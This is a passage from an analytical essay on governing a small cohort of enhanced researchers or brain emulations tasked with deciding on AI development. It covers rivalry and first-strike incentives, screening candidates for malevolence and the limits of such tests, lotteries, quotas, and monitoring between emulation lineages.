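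Giving everyone the same moral treatment would also add a shared cause of value divergence. If it made all twenty people too trusting, they might cooperate smoothly with a colleague who was concealing a dangerous plan. The authority would have to test the treatment separately from the cognitive enhancement and measure whether treated people still challenged one another.

### When rivals restrain one another

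Benson-Tilsen warned in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that a united cohort may overlook its members' flaws. People in a friendly team may hesitate to embarrass a colleague. Rival factions have a stronger incentive to look for flaws, because someone who expects to lose influence if a rival's design succeeds has good reason to examine it closely.

Rival factions check each other best when they can inspect each other's work and none can launch a system alone. They then have to persuade people outside their faction, which gives them a reason to answer criticism. The check is weaker if everyone dismisses objections as partisan. It also fails for assumptions the factions share, since no faction gains by attacking an assumption its own design depends on.

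Rivalry becomes much more dangerous if the first faction to act can win. Suppose whichever faction starts its own AI system first has a 90% chance of taking control, and the other has 10%. Each loses 20% of the value of control in a showdown. Each can therefore expect 90% − 20% = 70% of that value by acting first, and will accept a peaceful arrangement only if it gets at least that much. They can't both get 70%, so each has a reason to act first.

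Fearon gives the general condition. If p₁ is A's chance of winning when A moves first, p₂ its chance when B moves first, and a and b are the two sides' costs, no peaceful division is stable when:

p₁ − p₂ > a + b

In the example, moving first gives an advantage of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the costs add up to 0.4. If the system needs keys from both factions, neither can gain by moving first. With even odds in a showdown, each would accept anything above 30%, as in the $100 example.

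Fear of an accident can have a similar effect. If each faction believed that it would lose 45% of the value of control by launching hastily, moving first would be worth only 45%, and an equal division would satisfy both. The restraint disappears if one faction thinks its own design is safe. Its rivals' warnings may not change its mind, because the rivals would want to slow it down whether or not the danger was real.

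Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been large enough to cause war by itself. He thinks it more often narrows the range of acceptable deals and makes other problems worse. European leaders who thought the advantage was large in 1914 had already lived in peace with the same weapons. This history is less reassuring about enhanced researchers, because a new AI design or treatment could create a large advantage within months. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to countries and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence.

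Enhancement could also start such a race outside the cohort. Benson-Tilsen suggests that AI developers might hurry to finish before enhanced people could stop or replace them. Governments might also pursue AI more urgently if another country had enhancement and refused to share it. Either race would weaken the halt meant to give the researchers time. Sharing the treatment, or at least its results, would give other governments less reason to hurry.

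Rivals may also stop checking each other because they have made a deal. Two factions could agree to approve each other's favourite project, to the detriment of everyone outside the cohort. By Fearon's reasoning, the more their conflict harms them, the more both gain from such a deal. An authority that relies on rivalry therefore still needs outsiders who can inspect the work and refuse permission to launch.

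## Choosing and screening the people

Enhancement may change a researcher's values, but some candidates may already be dangerous. The authority can try to screen them out, although the cleverest will be the hardest to detect. Its selection method can also produce a group of researchers who share weaknesses.

### The case for screening

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that whoever creates the first emulations should screen the candidates for malevolence. It defines malevolent people as those with very high levels of at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of self-importance), psychopathy (callousness and a lack of guilt) and sadism (pleasure in other people's pain). Most people have a little of these traits, but Althaus and Baumann worry about the few who would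 torture or betray friends to keep power.

Their main historical examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They accept that extremist ideologies have plausibly done more harm than individual personalities, and that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who caused disasters. But Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm, which suggests that the person in charge matters too. Malevolent people also tend to want power, so they may be more common among leaders than in the general population.

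Screening matters most when one person will have unusual influence. The first emulations could shape everything that follows, and each could be copied many times. Althaus and Baumann think the risks from extremely intelligent sadists or psychopaths would outweigh any plausible benefits of enhancing them. They don't advocate genetic enhancement, but if it happens, they want parents to be able to avoid embryos with extreme genetic scores for malevolent traits, such as those above the 99th percentile.

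With present knowledge, screening out high genetic scores for malevolence would achieve little. If common genetic variants explain only about 10% of the differences in malevolence, as they do for personality, and both the scores and the trait are normally distributed, avoiding the top 1% of scores would prevent only about 6% of the births of people in the top 1% for malevolence.

### Why clever candidates pass

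Most tests of malevolence are interviews or self-report questionnaires, and a candidate who wants a place can lie. In *The “g” in Faking*, Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018) measured how well people can fake their answers. They asked 210 people to answer personality questionnaires as if applying to be a pilot, a tour guide or a radio or television announcer, then compared the answers with an ideal profile for each job, based on ratings by people who do it. Cognitive abilities explained 39% of the differences in how well people reproduced the profile's pattern of high and low traits, and general knowledge helped the most. These abilities explained almost none of the differences in how close people came to the profile's overall level.

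The faking scores were not very reliable, so 39% is a rough figure. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* also found that more intelligent people faked more in a high-stakes assessment, though the correlations were weak to moderate. An authority looking for brilliant researchers would therefore give questionnaires to the people best able to fake them. Less able candidates can get help from AI. *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that many job applicants already use it to complete such tests.

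Psychologists have also learned about malevolence largely from people who got caught. The standard checklist for psychopathy covers cruelty, manipulation and a lack of guilt, as well as impulsiveness and angry outbursts. Althaus and Baumann point out that cruel, manipulative people with good self-control are probably more dangerous than people with all these features, and are less likely to end up in prison or therapy, where they might be diagnosed. Tests of social understanding may not help either, because according to Anomaly and colleagues, psychopaths are very good at recognising what other people feel but don't care.

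Deceiving former colleagues is harder than cheating on a questionnaire, but a charming candidate may have deceived them for years or may bribe them to lie. People with experience in judging others can still misjudge them. Churchill once remarked that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Althaus and Baumann note that leaders may say such things for political reasons.

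Brain scans might reveal whether candidates feel pleasure, or a lack of distress, when they see someone in pain. But researchers would have to develop the method on known psychopaths, who differ from undiagnosed ones. For now, the best model may be the background check for a top-secret security clearance, in which investigators interview former spouses and neighbours and read medical records. Many people accept this when the stakes are high, though they would not for a routine job. The authority could also test candidates covertly, as some police forces test their officers.

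### What a good test leaves behind

Suppose 5% of candidates are dangerous, and the authority's test catches 80% of them but wrongly rejects 10% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 candidates, 50 are dangerous, and 10 of these pass. Of the 950 harmless candidates, 855 pass. So 10 of the 865 people who pass, or about 1.2%, are dangerous. If the authority picks 20 of those 865 at random, the chance of including at least one dangerous person is 1 − (1 − 0.012)^20, or about 21%.

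The 5% is only an assumption, but it is close to one estimate of how common psychopathy is. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies, with 11,497 adults in total, and estimated a prevalence of 4.5%. Prevalence was higher in samples from organisations than among students or the general public. It was only 1.2% in studies that used the standard checklist, which draws on case files as well as an interview. The checklist may miss some of the people who matter here, because psychologists developed it in prisons and it gives weight to criminal behaviour. On the other hand, many people with psychopathy would never try to seize control of an AI project.

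The next table varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Dangerous people among those who pass | Chance that twenty include at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 5% | 64% |
| The test described above | 1.2% | 21% |
| 10% of candidates are dangerous | 2.4% | 39% |
| 1.2% of candidates are dangerous | 0.3% | 5% |
| The test catches only 30% | 3.9% | 55% |
| Candidates must also pass a second, independent test | 0.3% | 5% |

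A second test helps this much only if the people who fool it are different from those who fooled the first. If half the dangerous candidates who fooled the first test also fool the second, the chance of including at least one dangerous person is 12%.

Screening before enhancement also can't detect changes that happen later. If enhancement gives each person an independent 5% chance of diverging, the chance that the cohort contains at least one dangerous member is 72% with the original test and 87% without it.

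### False accusations and misuse

The test in the example rejects 135 people, of whom 95, or about seven in ten, are harmless. If the authority published the results, it would wrongly label those 95 people as dangerous. It should therefore keep the results private and treat a rejection only as a reason not to give somebody this particular job.

Althaus and Baumann warn that governments might falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths. They are especially worried that a regime might use genetic selection to eliminate rebelliousness and independence by labelling them "antisocial tendencies". The authority could also mislabel candidates by accident. Examiners may see a candidate who argues with them as hostile, but the same person might later be the researcher who refuses to approve an unsafe design.

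One protection is to fix the criteria before anybody knows who the candidates are, and to let an outside body hear appeals. Publishing the criteria would make it harder to reject opponents on a pretext, but dishonest candidates would also learn what to fake. The authority could publish the standards but keep the test questions and covert tests secret from everyone except an independent reviewer.

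### How selection makes people alike

Any strict test reduces variety in the trait it measures. If the authority accepts only the top tenth of candidates on a normally distributed trait, the standard deviation in the accepted group is about 41% of the original. But another trait that correlates with the first at 0.5 keeps 89% of its standard deviation. Researchers who pass the same honesty test may therefore still differ in most other ways.

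The greater danger is that several dangerous people get through the same gap in the test. Suppose the test catches 89% of dangerous candidates normally but none if the answers have leaked. If the chance of a leak is 10%, it catches 80% on average. Compared with a test that always catches 80%, the chance that the cohort includes a dangerous person falls from 21% to 18%, but the chance that it includes three or more rises from 0.15% to 1%.

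Selecting for kindness and trust can make a manipulative person who passes the screening more dangerous. Anomaly and colleagues point out that a population of highly compassionate people gives selfish people an opportunity to exploit them. One manipulative researcher might find it easy to win over nineteen trusting colleagues, so the authority needs some members who are honest but suspicious.

A screening committee adds its own biases. Althaus and Baumann observe that people readily see their political opponents as malevolent and overlook the misdeeds of their own side. A committee drawn from one political or intellectual movement may therefore reject sound outsiders and approve a dangerous insider. Changing the questions won't correct this if the same people judge the answers.

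The volunteers may also have traits in common before anyone tests them. For *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007), Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed two versions of a newspaper advertisement for a psychological study, identical except that one mentioned "prison life". People who answered that version scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, Machiavellianism, narcissism and social dominance, and lower on empathy and altruism. According to The Psychologist, the study compared 30 volunteers for the prison study with 61 for the other after excluding people with mental health problems or a criminal or antisocial background, so ordinary screening had not removed the difference.

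An advertisement for people who want to become far more intelligent and decide the future of AI might attract a different unusual group. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that early users may be unusually willing to break norms, because they are the people who ignore reasons for caution. They may be reckless, overconfident or too optimistic about technology. Parents who enhance their children may want to enlist them in a cause. Governments that defy international pressure against enhancement may also defy limits on AI.

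Benson-Tilsen cites no measurements for this, but it is plausible for the first few users of a risky and controversial treatment. It is much less plausible once the treatment is ordinary. It would also be unwise to reject everyone who breaks norms. Anomaly and colleagues argue that some nonconformists help a society abandon oppressive rules, while people who obsessively enforce every rule can do harm. The selectors should ask which rules a candidate has broken, who bore the risk and whether the candidate was open about it.

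The authority can also recruit people who did not apply. It could approach researchers who have no particular wish for power, perhaps including some who opposed the project, and ask them to serve for a limited time.

### Separate committees, lotteries and quotas

Four committees could each choose five researchers, using their own tests and recruiting in different places. Suppose each committee has an independent 10% chance of being so corrupt or mistaken that all its choices are dangerous. If one committee chose all twenty, the whole cohort would have a 10% chance of being dangerous. With four committees, the chance that at least one fails is 34%, but a dangerous majority requires at least three failures, which has a probability of about 0.4%. The chance of two or more failures is 5%, and that would produce at least ten dangerous researchers, enough to block any step that needs eleven votes.

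Separate committees are therefore useful only if cohort members can't act alone and the committees are independent. Committees that share an adviser or a test supplier may all make the same mistake. The authority could instead let every committee veto every candidate. A dangerous candidate would then have to fool all four committees, but so many vetoes could leave a cohort of inoffensive people who resemble one another.

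A lottery among those who pass prevents a committee from giving places to its friends. It also stops the authority from relying too heavily on test scores. Suppose the ten dangerous candidates who passed earlier had given perfect answers, and that 100 harmless candidates also got top marks. If the authority picked its twenty researchers from these 110 people, it would have an 88% chance of including at least one dangerous person. Drawing lots among all 865 people who passed would reduce this to 21%.

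Althaus and Baumann note that people chosen for posts by lot are as likely to be malevolent as anyone else. A lottery may therefore be better than fierce competition for power, if ruthless people win such competitions, but worse than a selection procedure that works. An authority can combine screening with a lottery by drawing lots among the candidates who pass. The most able candidate may lose the draw, so the authority should set a high minimum standard first. The lottery also can't correct a biased pool of volunteers.

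A random draw can also leave out a viewpoint. If 5% of the people who pass belong to a particular moral tradition, a draw of twenty will contain none of them 36% of the time. Quotas can prevent this. The authority can easily verify nationality or profession, but these are poor guides to values. A quota for moral outlook targets values more directly, but candidates can fake an outlook just as they can fake honesty. What they wrote and did before the project existed is better evidence than what they tell the selectors.

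Quotas can also encourage people to act as delegates of the group that qualified them. Two quotas of ten would create the large camps that make conflict more likely. It would be safer to use several small, overlapping quotas, draw lots within them and tell the winners that they don't represent anybody.

### Enhancement for everyone

All these methods work only if someone can control who receives enhancement. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen calls restricted access largely infeasible and ethically very fraught. He thinks an inventor has a strong moral reason to share an effective method, though not a duty to share it immediately. Withholding it would also cause conflict, and he thinks people would be justified in objecting. The case for sharing is strongest for reproductive genetics, because parents already use it to reduce their children's risk of disease. An authority could hardly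 allow this while reserving the same technology for a few people.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* gives another argument for open access. Societies usually work because a moral majority restrains the people who break its rules. If only a small group has a powerful technology, people with bad aims might capture it and escape this restraint, or having the technology might lead the group itself to misbehave. If everyone has it, the majority also becomes better at restraining others.

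However, enhanced people would take forty years to become a majority even if every child born from now on received a genetic enhancement, assuming that people live for eighty years and the number of births stays the same. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges in part 2 that most people alive today would gain little from genetic methods, and that society might be worse at noticing when enhanced people lie, or at punishing them. AI researchers might then stay ahead of regulators, as tax evaders and media pirates do.

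A majority can also stop a dangerous act only if it notices in time and wants to stop it. One commenter on the post pointed out that millions of people already have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Greater intelligence may not lead people to work on the problem. An authority that chooses a team can assign its members to work on AI risk, watch them closely and keep dangerous equipment away from everyone else. A team of twenty also has fewer people who might act alone than an enhanced population does.

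But whoever captures the small team captures all the enhanced people at once, which is the weakness Benson-Tilsen describes. Careful screening could make this worse if it leads the public to trust the team too much.

Anomaly and colleagues prefer a few simple rules because they accept regulatory parsimony, the political theorist Amy Gutmann's principle that there should be only as much oversight as safety, fairness and similar aims require. Large companies can cope with complicated laws more easily than small ones, and rich people can travel or use a black market to get what their own country forbids. Regulators also have parochial views about which traits matter, and detailed rules can make the public too confident in their wisdom.

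This is a good argument against letting officials decide which families may enhance a child. It is weaker against screening people for a job in which one mistake could kill everyone. Anomaly and colleagues accept laws against serious harms, if the laws are few and broad. The authority could follow this advice by separating enhancement from power over AI. Anyone could receive a safe treatment under general rules, nobody could build dangerous AI alone, and only people who passed strict checks could vote on whether to build it. The team would then face outside critics as intelligent as its own members.

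### Several lineages

If emulation works, the authority could take a middle course between twenty different people and twenty copies of one by making four copies of each of five templates. Suppose each template's lineage has an independent 5% chance of diverging, and that all copies in a lineage diverge together. The chance that at least one lineage diverges is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. A majority of the twenty copies diverges only if at least three lineages do, which has a chance of about 0.12%.

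The last two columns of the table use the earlier common cause, with its 2% shared risk and 3% individual risk.

| Design | Any divergence, independent | Divergent majority, independent | Any divergence, common cause | Divergent majority, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty copies of one template | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Four copies of each of five templates | 23% | 0.12% | 16% | 2% |
| Twenty different people | 64% | 5 in 10 billion | 47% | 2% |

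When divergence has a common cause, five lineages (four copies of each of five people) protect against a divergent majority about as well as twenty different people do, with a much lower risk that somebody goes wrong alone. They also keep most of the variety in problem-solving. In the earlier example of a problem that needs one particular idea, the five lineages would succeed 83% of the time, compared with 88% for twenty different people and 49% for twenty copies of one person.

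The disadvantage is that the authority must examine five minds. If the testers divide 3,000 tests equally among five templates, a template that betrays the authority in one in every 1,000 tempting situations has a 55% chance of passing all 600 of its tests, compared with a 5% chance of passing all 3,000. The authority should therefore add lineages only as fast as it can test them properly.

Shulman describes how two countries that distrust each other, each with a government made up of copies from its own lineage, could monitor an agreement not to develop a dangerous technology. Copies from both lineages would form joint inspection teams. The inspectors would run inside a program whose code anyone can read, which protects them from tampering, and all of them could check the data from its sensors. Each inspector would have an independent way to warn the outside world. Their messages would be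 public, and short so that they couldn't easily contain hidden codes. The countries would regularly return the inspectors to their saved states, so neither would have to fear that the other will use what the inspectors learned to plan an attack.

The authority could let all five lineages inspect its experiments in the same way. A divergent lineage would then have to hide its work from four others, any of which could report it. This works only if the shared program is secure, because a flaw in it could let one lineage deceive all the inspectors. Resets could also weaken the inspections, because an inspector who can't remember last month's visit may miss a violation that develops slowly, unless the program keeps records that nobody can alter.

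Competition could gradually remove this protection. Shulman expects that in an unregulated market, where wages barely cover the cost of running an emulation, even a modest advantage in productivity would let one lineage outbid the others for computers. Suppose five lineages start with equal numbers and one grows 2% faster per week than the rest. It would make up half the population after about 70 weeks and 90% after about three and a half years. A country that limited this growth could fall behind one that did not, so governments would be under pressure to allow it. Althaus and Baumann similarly warn that even if none of the first emulations are malevolent, competition may change the mix later.

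The same thing could happen inside the authority's project if managers keep replacing copies from slower lineages with copies of the most productive researcher. Each replacement would look sensible, but the project would end up with copies of only one person. The authority could prevent this by giving each lineage one vote, however many copies it has, and reserving enough computing power for each to check the others' work. These guarantees will hold only while no single lineage controls the computers.
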